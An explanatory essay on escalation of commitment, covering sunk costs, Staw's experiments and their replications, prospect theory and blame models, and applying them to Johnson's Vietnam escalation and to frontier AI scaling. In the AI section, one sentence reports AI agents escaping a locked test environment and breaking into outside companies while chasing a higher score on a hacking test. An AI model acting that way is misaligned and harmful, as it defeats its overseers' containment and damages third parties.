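# Why leaders escalate risky projects they doubt: Vietnam, escalation of commitment and frontier AI

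## What does it mean to escalate a project one doubts?

Leaders sometimes put more into a project they doubt. On 6 March 1965, President Lyndon Johnson told a senator that he saw "no daylight" in Vietnam, and two days later the first American combat troops landed there on his orders, as Coleman and Selverstone recount in *Lyndon B. Johnson and the Vietnam War*. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, signed a public statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and OpenAI has kept building more powerful models since.

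Researchers who study organisations use the term escalation of commitment for the general pattern of putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is going badly. De-escalation means reducing or ending the commitment. The psychologist Barry Staw first demonstrated the pattern experimentally in 1976, with business students, and a large literature has followed.

*When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) gives three conditions for escalation of commitment: the decision maker has already spent resources that cannot be recovered, has received news that the project is falling short of expectations, and has a real choice between continuing and pulling out. The first condition distinguishes escalation from a new investment, and the second distinguishes it from carrying out a plan.

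The third condition is the hardest to recognise in practice, because continuing may not feel like a decision. Feldman and Wong asked students in Hong Kong to imagine running a $10 million radar project that had spent half its budget when a rival launched a better product. For some, the project would close unless they authorised the next year's funding, while for others it would continue unless they ordered a halt. On a scale of 0 to 100, willingness to proceed averaged 57 in the first group and 40 in the second. Across four experiments the difference was smaller but persisted. After bad news, people apparently want to do something, so they lean towards whichever option looks like action. A general's request for more troops puts a president in much the same position as the first group, because approving it means acting and refusing it can look like doing nothing.

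Kelly and Milkman's *Escalation of Commitment* uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where objective evidence shows that further investment is unwise. That definition suits a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the facts, but it is awkward for wars and new technologies, where people usually disagree about whether going on is wise. The wider definition leaves that question open, so calling a decision an escalation does not imply that it was a mistake.

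### Sunk costs and ordinary persistence

A sunk cost is money, time, effort or lives already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose a company sets out to develop a product for $50 million. It has spent $30 million when a competitor appears and the sales forecast collapses. Finishing will cost another $20 million. Whether the company should finish depends on how far the forecast has fallen.

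| | Product will now earn $15 million | Product will now earn $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Finish: gain or loss from today | −$5 million | +$5 million |
| Stop: gain or loss from today | 0 | 0 |
| Finish: gain or loss on the whole project | −$35 million | −$25 million |
| Stop: gain or loss on the whole project | −$30 million | −$30 million |

The $30 million lowers both totals by the same amount, so it cannot change which option is better. The company should stop in the first case but finish in the second, even though the project as a whole will lose money and nobody who had foreseen the sales would have started it. Past spending should affect the decision only through the work it paid for, which nobody has to repeat. The low cost of finishing already reflects that work, so counting it again as a reason to continue would be an error.

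People make this error readily. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe two friends with tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. The one who got his ticket free stays at home, and the one who paid $12 wants to go, although the $12 is gone either way. They found the same reasoning in the United States Senate, where two senators argued in 1981 that stopping work on an expensive canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, would waste the money already invested. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but the senators evidently expected this argument to persuade. Some Americans similarly argued that peace in Vietnam without victory would waste the lives already lost.

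Persistence after bad news is nonetheless often right. Most difficult projects look like failures at some stage, and Kelly and Milkman accept that investing more in a failing project is in many situations the best course. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) go further in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, arguing that a rational person will often respond to sunk costs because past spending carries information, because a reputation is at stake, or because money and time are short. Much of this is compatible with the table. A reputation for seeing things through, for example, is a future benefit and so belongs in the calculation. The philosopher Doody defends honouring sunk costs more directly, arguing that people reasonably want others to be able to tell a coherent story about their lives that does not expose their misjudgements and make them look like poor teammates. That may excuse a private person for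 finishing a dull novel, but it is a weaker defence for an official committing other people's money or lives.

When a decision maker has spent heavily on a project and then spends more, that alone proves very little. We also have to know what they expected from the next step and what the alternatives were.

### The war in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, guerrillas in South Vietnam, fought the South Vietnamese government and the United States. China and the Soviet Union armed the North, while South Korea, Australia and a few other countries sent troops to help the South. American involvement grew slowly at first. According to Coleman and Selverstone, President John F. Kennedy raised the number of military advisers from just under 700 in 1961 to more than 16,000 by the autumn of 1963, but this improved neither the fight against the guerrillas nor the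 stability of the government in Saigon. That November, South Vietnamese generals overthrew and killed their president, Ngo Dinh Diem. Three weeks later an assassin killed Kennedy, and Johnson inherited the war.

In August 1964, after two reported attacks on American ships, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Johnson took the decisive steps the following year. In February 1965, after attacks on American installations killed 32 Americans, he ordered a sustained bombing campaign against the North. Marines landed in March to guard an air base, and by April they had permission to go on the offensive. In June the American commander, General William Westmoreland, asked for a force of roughly 184,000 because the bombing had not stopped the North from supplying the guerrillas. In late July Johnson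 approved sending 50,000 more troops immediately and privately agreed to another 50,000 before the end of the year, as Logevall recounts in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004).

| End of year | US troops in Vietnam | Americans killed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | about 23,000 | 216 |
| 1965 | about 184,000 | 1,928 |
| 1968 | about 536,000 | 16,899 |

In March 1968 Johnson announced that he would not run again. Troop numbers peaked at 543,000 in April 1969, according to *Week of April 9*, a page on a website commemorating the war. In *The War in Numbers*, the historian Moïse judges the official troop counts accurate but incomplete, because they leave out Americans on ships offshore and at the bases in Thailand, Okinawa and Guam that handled much of the bombing. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, began withdrawing troops in 1969, the last left in 1973, and North Vietnam captured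 Saigon in 1975. The war killed about 58,000 Americans and more than a million Vietnamese.

All three conditions for escalation were in place by the summer of 1965, although Johnson might have disputed the third. "I guess we've got no choice," he said of sending the Marines. He was certainly offered few options. In late 1964 a task force had settled on three, none of which was withdrawal: continue as before, strike hard at the North, or raise the pressure gradually. But Undersecretary of State George Ball and Mike Mansfield, the leader of Johnson's own party in the Senate, both argued against the expansion, so Johnson did have a choice, though an unwelcome one.

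### Frontier AI and scaling

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A single model can write prose, program computers and carry out long tasks on its own, while older AI systems mostly did one job.

Developers build these models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they discover much of what a new model can do, including any dangerous abilities, by testing it once it exists.

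Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and research effort. A model's guesses improve fairly predictably as these inputs grow. A company can therefore commit money to its next model with some confidence that it will be better, but much less about which new abilities it will have.

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models available to the public. Meta is another large American developer. Chinese companies are some months behind and release many of their models for anyone to download. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the construction of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. Only part of this spending is a sunk cost. The electricity and staff time that went into a finished model cannot be recovered, but the owner of a data centre full of chips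 can still use it to serve customers with existing models or rent it to somebody else. A planned purchase is not a sunk cost while the buyer can still cancel it.

The start of a large pretraining run is a natural point for a company to stop or wait, but whether it has a real choice is disputed. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They said no company could hold back alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

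### Doubt about success and doubt about safety

Johnson had doubts about success, meaning the belief that a project will probably not reach its goal. Altman's doubts were about safety, meaning the belief that a project may cause great harm, even or especially if it reaches its goal.

American officials mostly had the first kind of doubt. In a call on 21 June 1965, about a month before he approved the large troop increase, Johnson told his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that he was depressed about the war. He said of the enemy, "I don't believe they're ever going to quit", according to the transcript published as the Miller Center's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 21 June 1965*. In a longer extract published by American RadioWorks, a radio documentary producer, he adds that he sees no military or diplomatic plan for victory. AI leaders and researchers mostly state the second kind.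 Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI and signed the petition, expressed fear of rapid progress rather than failure when he compared the coming growth in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Both kinds of doubt can arise in either case. Johnson's circle also worried that bombing Hanoi might provoke China, which is a doubt about safety, and an AI executive can privately worry that the investment will never pay off. Still, the emphasis differs enough that conclusions about one case can't be applied to the other without further argument.

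Escalation of commitment requires bad news about the project. In Vietnam, the bad news was that the project was failing. The bombing had not swayed Hanoi, and the government in Saigon kept collapsing. In AI, worrying news is often also news of success. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill. Anyone worried about safety would say the project was going badly, though it was going well if judged only by capability. Calling continued scaling an escalation of commitment therefore requires an argument that danger counts as bad news in the same way that failure does.

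Adding resources also affects the doubt differently in the two cases. If more troops had improved the odds of winning, they would have eased Johnson's doubt. More computing power makes a model more capable, which can deepen doubts about its safety unless enough of the effort goes into safeguards. The motives may differ too, since reluctance to admit failure is a plausible reason for staying in a losing war but less easily explains why a company continues with a product that improves every few months. To apply to AI, an explanation taken from Vietnam has to account for why leaders escalate a project that is meeting its own goals.

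Johnson and Altman also differed in who heard their doubts. Johnson voiced his in phone calls that he secretly recorded, while his administration projected confidence. When he needed about $700 million more for military operations in the spring of 1965, he avoided an open-ended debate in Congress about where the war was heading. Altman told reporters at the Capitol in 2026 that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development as models grow more powerful.

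Private remarks are usually better evidence of what someone believes because the speaker has less of an audience to impress, though even on the telephone a president may be lobbying the person at the other end. A company's public warning can be sincere and still help it recruit staff or influence regulation, so the warning needs checking against what the company does. Public warnings also give other people the chance to act. Congress voted for war funds in 1965 without knowing how little hope the president had. Legislators in 2026 have heard the AI companies' general fears from the companies themselves, so development cannot be continuing because those fears were concealed.

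## Why do people put more into a failing course of action?

Psychologists have proposed that people keep investing because they want to prove they were right to start, hate to waste what they have spent, and become more willing to gamble when they are already losing. They have tested these ideas mostly on students making imaginary business decisions. The sunk cost effect has held up fairly well, but the most famous experiment on escalation has not.

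### Staw's experiment and self-justification

In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois a case about a company whose earnings were falling. The students played its financial officer and had $10 million to invest in either consumer products or industrial products, the company's two divisions in the case. The case then moved forward five years, and the students saw how both had performed and divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

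Staw varied who made the first decision and how it turned out. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that an earlier financial officer had chosen it. Some then saw that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and the rest saw the opposite. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million each student gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

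Students who had picked a division and then watched it do badly gave it $13.1 million on average, about two thirds of the money. The other three groups averaged between $8.4 million and $9.4 million. Staw concluded that the students were justifying themselves. Moving the money elsewhere would have meant admitting a mistake, but a second investment might still turn the first into a success. Students who had inherited the decision had no mistake of their own to admit. Staw named the paper *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* after a Pete Seeger song about a captain who orders his platoon ever deeper into a river. Listeners in 1967 took the song to be about Johnson and Vietnam.

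In later experiments, participants who had started a project judged new information about it more favourably, which accounted for part of their extra spending. This may be one way self-justification works. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) describes a test on 257 undergraduates in which responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but escalation could occur without them.

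Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's main result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, put people in the position that had produced the $13.1 million and observed no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funds. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave the case to 365 Polish speakers and found that it made no difference who had made the first decision. However, they left out one of Staw's steps, in which the responsible students explained their first choice in writing. Writing the explanation may have strengthened the students' need to defend that choice.

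In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) publicly registered their analysis plan, then followed the original procedure more closely with 400 online participants. They reproduced only part of the result.

| Average given to the division chosen first | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | $13.1 million | $8.4 million |
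| Own choice, good results | $9.2 million | $11.5 million |
| Another officer's choice, bad results | $9.4 million | $7.0 million |
| Another officer's choice, good results | $8.4 million | $9.0 million |

Participants in Dhanda's study gave a division more money if they had chosen it themselves, whether it had done well or badly. But when it had done badly, they still gave most of the money to the other division.

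Self-justification can't easily explain why people favour their own successful choices, since a success needs no defence. A simpler explanation is preference. People who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited a decision would have chosen differently. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed this kind of explanation in 2009. If they are right, some of what looks like self-justification is people honestly holding the same opinion after bad news. A founder may keep backing a project for the same reasons they started it.

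### Administrators who might lose their jobs

Staw's students answered only to the experimenter, but leaders usually have to justify themselves to voters, boards or superiors who can remove them. Fox and Staw tried to simulate this pressure in *The Trapped Administrator* (1979). They had business students play administrators whose chosen course of action had produced bad results, and varied how secure the administrator's job was and how much resistance the policy had met. Students playing administrators with both insecure jobs and stiff resistance were the most likely to commit more to the failing policy.

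Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to the fear of a loss on one's watch, meaning a failure that becomes visible while a leader is in charge, so that the leader takes the blame. The administrator in it also has a practical reason to continue, since they might lose their job if they admit failure, and a late success would silence their opponents. An administrator with no psychological need to feel vindicated might make the same choice out of self-interest, a possibility economists have studied in models of reputation and blame.

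The evidence is thin, though, because the students were only pretending to have jobs they could lose, and few researchers followed up on the experiment. More than forty years later, *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) still described it as a notable exception to the field's neglect of social causes.

### The sunk cost experiments

Arkes and Blumer thought that people honour sunk costs mainly because they don't want to appear wasteful. In one of their ten experiments, students imagined paying $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and then $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But when other students imagined winning a free choice between the same trips, 44 of 86 also chose the more expensive Michigan trip. Sunk costs can't explain their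 choice, because these students had spent nothing. Some in both groups may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

The theatre experiment avoided this problem and used real money. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people buying season tickets at Ohio University's theatre to pay the normal price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. All the tickets covered the same plays. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each of the discounted groups. The evidence is modest, since the differences were barely statistically significant and the groups did not differ reliably in the second half of the season, apparently because the effect of a sunk cost fades with time.

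The effect was much larger in a hypothetical case closer to the decisions firms and governments make. In it, the president of an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of the 48 students asked whether to spend the last 10% of the budget, 41 said yes. Only 10 of the 60 people in another group agreed to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane when nothing had yet been invested.

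This comparison has a weakness too, because students might doubt that $1 million could pay for a whole new plane. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. The new price was more believable, but it was also ten times the cost of finishing the first plane. In scenarios like this, people may be responding to how close the project is to being finished, as well as to the money already spent.

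Arkes and Blumer then asked new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average estimate was 41% for the nearly finished plane and 34% for the one not yet begun. Past spending made people slightly more optimistic, but on average they still thought the nearly finished plane would more likely fail than succeed. If the students in the earlier group felt the same way, most of them were willing to put more into a project they doubted. That might be sensible, since a 41% chance of success can justify a small final payment if the profit would be large enough.

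Personal involvement mattered less than the self-justification theory would suggest. When the story was about "Acme Airlines" and the students were only giving an opinion, 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane. Training in economics also made little difference. In a class that had covered sunk costs earlier that term, about a third of the students chose the more expensive ski trip, a similar share to that among students who had never studied economics.

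Anyone who understands this tendency can exploit it. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licences, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and nobody in their right mind would stop the industry.

Later work mostly supports the sunk cost effect, at least in hypothetical scenarios. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pools 20 experiments and reports a large effect, which is larger for information technology projects. There is also some evidence that people are motivated by avoiding waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes and reproduced two of the results. In one of those two scenarios, participants rated minimising waste as their most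 important reason.

Results with real rewards are more mixed. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a strictly better one. Most switched, but 23% kept the worse lottery. People's general tendency to overvalue what they own explained only about a third of this. But Białek and colleagues cite a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in traditional imaginary scenarios and did the reverse in a task where the experimenters observed their actual behaviour.

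### Prospect theory: gambling to get back to even

In 1986 Glen Whyte argued that escalation could be explained without self-justification. He drew on prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between risks. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the position they started from. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but each further loss hurts less than the one before.

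In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a gain of x has a felt value of x^0.88, and a loss of x has one of −2.25 × x^0.88. Suppose a project has already lost $100 million. Continuing will cost another $110 million, with an even chance of recovering everything or nothing.

| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | Lose 100 for certain | Even chance of losing 210 or nothing |
| Average loss | 100 | 105 |
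| Calculation | −2.25 × 100^0.88 | ½ × (−2.25 × 210^0.88) |
| Felt value | −129.5 | −124.4 |

Continuing loses more on average but feels better, because losing 210 does not feel 2.1 times as bad as losing 100. The decision depends on how much less each further loss hurts and on the choice of reference point. The loss-aversion multiplier of 2.25 does not affect it, because it applies equally to both options.

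If the decision maker has written off the first $100 million, stopping counts as zero, and continuing offers an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $110 million. The felt value of that gamble is about −42, so this person stops. A newcomer who regards the earlier losses as somebody else's should therefore find it easier to quit. Staw observed roughly this difference between students who had made the original decision and students who had inherited it, but the example produces it without anyone having to defend a past decision. Arkes and Blumer mention a similar pattern at racetracks, where long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many gamblers are behind.

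The calculation explains less of the escalation when a leader has almost lost hope. If the chance of full recovery is only one in ten, a fair bet would risk about $11 million more. The formula predicts that people are willing to risk about $13 million, which is only slightly higher. But under prospect theory, people also give small chances too much weight, and including Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of that tendency raises the figure to about $34 million. Most of a very pessimistic leader's temptation to escalate therefore comes from overrating the slim chance of recovery.

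Both explanations may be partly right. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) re-examined Staw's question using standard methods of experimental economics. They found that a financial loss and responsibility for the investment each changed how people reacted to bad news. The first result fits prospect theory, and self-justification could explain the second.

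### Groups, audiences and organisations

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research on escalation. It combines the results of many studies to estimate effects more reliably than any one study can, and it sorts the possible causes into four groups.

| Group of causes | Linked to more escalation | Linked to less escalation | Little effect |
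|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Uncertainty, signs of improving results, a stated preference for the original choice | High risk, information about other uses of the money, gathering more information | |
| Psychological | Money and time spent, personal responsibility, confidence, expertise, threats to self-esteem, being near completion | Anticipated regret, positive framing of the information | |
| Social | Strong group identity | | Public evaluation of the decision, resistance from others |
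| Structural | Conflict between the manager's interests and the organisation's | | |

The results support several explanations. Sunk costs and personal responsibility both matter. So does a stated preference for the original choice, which again makes it hard to separate self-justification from sincere belief. The evidence on regret is less settled. Some psychologists had argued that people persist because they fear finding out that an abandoned project would have succeeded. Dhanda and colleagues tested this idea on 568 people, using an imaginary bet about a late bus, and could not reproduce the original effect.

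Public evaluation had little effect, which counts against the idea that leaders escalate to avoid blame. Resistance from others also had little effect, contrary to what Fox and Staw's experiment would suggest. Dorison and colleagues later tested the effect of an audience directly by telling some of their 1,589 participants that another person would see whether they continued a failing project, and others that their choice would stay private. Those with an audience were no more likely to continue.

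However, an audience does reward persistence. In another experiment, Dorison and colleagues gave observers money they could entrust to someone who had either continued or abandoned a failing project. The observers entrusted 29% more to those who continued. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have learned long ago how others will judge them, and so behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

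These null results don't rule out fear of blame as a motive for leaders. In the experiment on audiences, participants risked at most receiving a little less money from a stranger, whereas a president can lose an election. The results count mainly against the idea that people in general escalate more because someone is watching. Historical records may be better evidence than these experiments of whether leaders do so when they could lose office.

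Structural causes are the least studied. Sleesman and colleagues found very little research on them and criticised the field for focusing on projects and individual psychology. The best-supported structural cause was what economists call an agency problem, in which managers gain from continuing a project that harms their organisation.

Other causes are organisational and can develop over years. People build careers on a project, bad news travels slowly through a large organisation, and some activities become so central to the organisation's identity that its members can hardly imagine giving them up. The American airline Pan Am sold its profitable hotel business in 1981 and kept flying at a loss for another decade. A half-hour exercise with one student cannot reproduce such slow processes, so the lack of strong experimental evidence for organisational causes is only weak evidence that they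 are unimportant.

### How far the experiments apply to real leaders

Most participants in the classic experiments were students, usually spending imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments have tested personal responsibility with real consequences. The results also vary between countries and settings. Białek and colleagues cite one experiment in which German participants escalated but Chinese participants did not, and another that found no escalation in marketing decisions.

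A few researchers have studied people closer to the decisions in question. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) ran their study in a functioning organisation and found that giving later decisions to someone other than the original decision maker reduced escalation only under some conditions. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted too long with a bad project affected the managers' later escalation differently from having abandoned a good one too early.

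Some of the best evidence with real stakes comes from professional basketball. In 1995 Staw and Hoang showed that American teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the annual draft, who are their most expensive choices, even after accounting for how well the players performed. In 1999 Camerer and Weber used better controls for the players' ability and still found escalation, but less of it. Experienced managers with a great deal to lose evidently do escalate, though perhaps less than the early studies implied.

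Even when people escalate, they may have good reason to. Northcraft and Wolf pointed out in 1984 that continuing made economic sense in many of the experiments on entrapment, where people suffer small, repeated losses while pursuing a goal. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may reasonably keep waiting, because the bus is probably closer than it was. The dollar auction, in which the losing bidder also pays, is different because each bid depends on what a rival will do.

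Staw's own case is similarly ambiguous. From five years of results, the students could tell which division had done better, but not where the next million dollars would do the most good. A struggling division may need the money more, so giving it $13 million was not necessarily a mistake. Staw could show, however, that students looking at the same figures spent differently depending on who had made the first choice.

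He could show this only because he had a comparison group. Nobody can rerun 1965 with a president who had no part in the earlier decisions on Vietnam. For a single leader, the best substitute is a record from the time of what they expected to happen and what they feared would follow if they stopped.

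## When does escalating pay for the leader but not for others?

A leader with accurate beliefs and no attachment to past decisions may still escalate a failing project, because they would be blamed now for stopping it but someone else may be blamed if it fails later. Economists and political scientists have studied this mainly in company managers and wartime leaders.

### A simple model of blame

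Suppose a project is going badly. Stopping now causes a loss of L, and the leader takes the blame for all of it. Continuing succeeds with probability p, in which case nobody loses anything. Otherwise the loss grows to L′, and with probability q it becomes visible only after the leader has left, so a successor takes the blame. If the leader cares only about blame, the expected costs of continuing are:

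- for everyone together: (1 − p) × L′
- for the leader: (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L′

Let L be 10, L′ be 20, p be 0.1 and q be 0.6, with losses measured in, say, billions of dollars or thousands of lives. The group's expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the project continues and 10 if it stops, so the group should stop. But the leader has only a 40% chance of still being in charge when a failure shows, so the leader's expected loss from continuing is 0.9 × 0.4 × 20 = 7.2. This is less than the 10 from stopping, so the leader continues.

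Even if the chance of success, p, were zero, this leader would do better to continue, losing 8 rather than the 10 lost by stopping. The group should continue only if the chance of success were at least 50%.

The result depends heavily on q. Continuing costs everyone together 18 in every row of this table, but the leader's share changes.

| Chance that a successor takes the blame (q) | Leader's expected cost of continuing | Leader's choice |
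|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | Stop |
| 0.2 | 14.4 | Stop |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | Stop |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | Continue |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | Continue |

The leader's choice changes when q is about 0.44, and time left in office is one of the main things that determine q. Suppose a doomed project has a one in four chance of being exposed each year it continues. A leader with one year left will probably be gone before the project is exposed, and loses 4.5 on average by continuing. The average loss is 7.9 with two years left and 10.4 with three. A leader who is about to leave therefore continues, while one with three or more years left stops.

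This assumes that the leader's departure date is fixed. A leader who faces an election, and would lose it by admitting failure, may continue just long enough to win. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, makes this pattern central to his account of Vietnam.

Few leaders care only about blame. If the leader in this model also gave the public's losses 35% as much weight as personal blame, escalating and stopping would be equally attractive, and with any more weight the leader would stop. The model also depends on someone being around later to take the blame, and there may be no one after the worst outcomes AI leaders warn about.

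### Managers who hide a mistake

Changing course can also reveal that a leader misjudged the situation. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) showed that this alone can make a rational manager persist. In their model, a manager chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the circumstances. Talented managers are more likely to know at the start which one it is. Managers who don't know have to guess, and they find out later, when switching would still earn more than it costs. The manager then looks for a new job. Employers can see which projects the manager chose and how the final one turned out, but not what the manager knew at the time.

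A manager who switches projects reveals that they did not recognise the right one at the start. Suppose that half of all managers are talented, and that 20% of the talented ones and 80% of the rest have to guess which project is right. An employer who sees a manager switch will conclude that the manager has only a 20% chance of being talented.

Now suppose managers who guessed wrong always carry on, and the right project succeeds 80% of the time and the wrong one 40%. An employer who sees a manager persist and fail will estimate a 40% chance that the manager is talented, because the right project sometimes fails too. Persisting and failing is therefore better for the manager's reputation than switching.

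In the model, the manager weighs the extra income from switching against the future wages they would lose by it. The manager owns the first business and so bears the cost of the mistake, but may still persist. An employee spending a company's money would have even less reason to switch.

Kanodia and colleagues also identified when this motive disappears. If employers can see everything the manager sees, they already know who guessed, so switching reveals nothing new. The motive also disappears if talented managers earn little more than others, or if employers are already almost certain how talented the manager is. An executive whose reputation is already settled, whether good or bad, therefore has little to lose by changing course.

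Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) tested the theory experimentally in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* and found that hidden information was a key factor in when people escalated. This is encouraging for organisations because they can change who sees a project's results more easily than they can change human psychology.

### Gambling for resurrection

Voters face a similar problem to those employers, since a head of state usually knows much more than they do about how a foreign war is going. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully monitor it. Voters' efforts to control a leader can encourage risk-taking. If they remove any leader who loses a war, one who is already losing has little reason to accept defeat.

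Gambling for resurrection means taking a bad bet because it is the only remaining chance of avoiding personal ruin. The bet can be worthwhile for the leader even when no successor will take the blame. Suppose a leader who fails is removed from office and loses 10, whether the country loses 10 or 20. If the leader stops now, both lose 10. If the leader continues, with a one in ten chance of success and no loss to either, the leader's expected loss falls to 9 while the country's rises to 18. Any chance of success is enough to make continuing better for the leader, because a bigger defeat brings the leader no further punishment.

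This argument works only if small and large defeats have similar consequences for the leader. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) found that this depends on the type of government. Goemans distinguished democracies and dictatorships from mixed regimes, which contain several competing groups but exclude much of the population from power. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to lose office and also face exile, prison or death whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous. Wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime was losing.

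In *War and Punishment*, Goemans argues that the other two types tend to abandon losing wars sooner, democracies to appease the public and dictatorships to avoid being overthrown by internal enemies. Among his main examples of the gamble are Germany and Russia in the First World War, whose leaders fought on even after realising they were losing.

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) studied 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003 to find out what leaders have to fear. He separated regular departures, such as election defeats and retirements, from irregular ones, such as coups and revolts, and recorded what happened to each leader in the year after they left office.

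| What happened within a year | After a regular departure | After an irregular departure |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 92% | 20% |
| Exile, prison or death | 8% | 80% |

About 18% of the leaders removed irregularly were killed. Losing a war raised the risk of irregular removal. Goemans suggests this is because a bad defeat convinces many people at once that the leader is incompetent, so plotters can expect others to join them. Officers who fear for their own careers after a defeat may also stage a coup as a gamble for resurrection. Greece's King Constantine I lost his throne after a disastrous war with Turkey.

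But defeat had no detectable effect on the risk of losing office in the regular way. This makes the theory harder to apply to democracies, where leaders mainly fear losing the next election. Voters also have other concerns, and Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections after winning wars. American presidents may have feared electoral punishment for a defeat more than the average record justified, or the average may combine leaders whom voters blamed with leaders they didn't.

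### Leaders who started the war

Sarah Croco's research supports the second possibility. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) calls a leader culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over during it and were politically connected to a culpable predecessor. She found that domestic audiences tended to punish culpable leaders who lost and to spare others who lost. Her slide presentation *Understanding Leader Behavior* describes an analysis of 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. The analysis accounted for the enemy's aims, the balance of forces and whether the state had joined the war voluntarily.

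In the blame model, suppose a new leader would take only a fifth of the blame for ending an inherited project. Stopping would then bring that leader a loss of 2 instead of 10. Continuing would make the project the new leader's own and still bring a loss of 7.2, so the leader stops, which is also what the group would want. A change of leadership is therefore a natural remedy, but only if the newcomer has no ties to the old decision.

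Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve favourable outcomes in Croco's data. Fear of punishment may have made them fight harder, in which case their persistence sometimes benefited the country too. But the difference could also arise because leaders who start wars can choose ones they expect to win, while a replacement may come to power because the war is going badly.

Croco applies the argument to the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in *Peace at What Price?*. In Vietnam, Johnson fits the definition of a culpable leader because he sent the first combat troops and had been Kennedy's vice president. Nixon belonged to the other party and had no such connection, so the theory suggests that he could have ended the war with relatively little political damage. Yet he took four years to withdraw. Either he expected more blame than the theory implies or he had other reasons to keep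 fighting.

### Do leaders escape blame for long failures?

The main objection to this account is that people also punish leaders for long and damaging failures. Escalation did not save Johnson's career, and he gave up on re-election in 1968. A leader who could foresee such punishment might prefer to take a smaller loss early.

The model already accounts for this, because the leader's penalty for a later failure is twice the penalty for stopping. With the other numbers unchanged, the penalty for a later failure would have to reach almost 28, nearly three times the penalty for stopping, before the leader would choose to stop. The leader is also comparing certain blame now with possible blame later, and a gamble that seemed worthwhile at the time can still end badly. Johnson's fate in 1968 is therefore weak evidence about whether escalation looked politically safer in 1965.

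This reply weakens the model, because suitable values of p, q and L′ can make almost any decision look self-interested. The model explains a particular decision only if there is independent evidence that the leader expected to be blamed for stopping and to suffer less by continuing.

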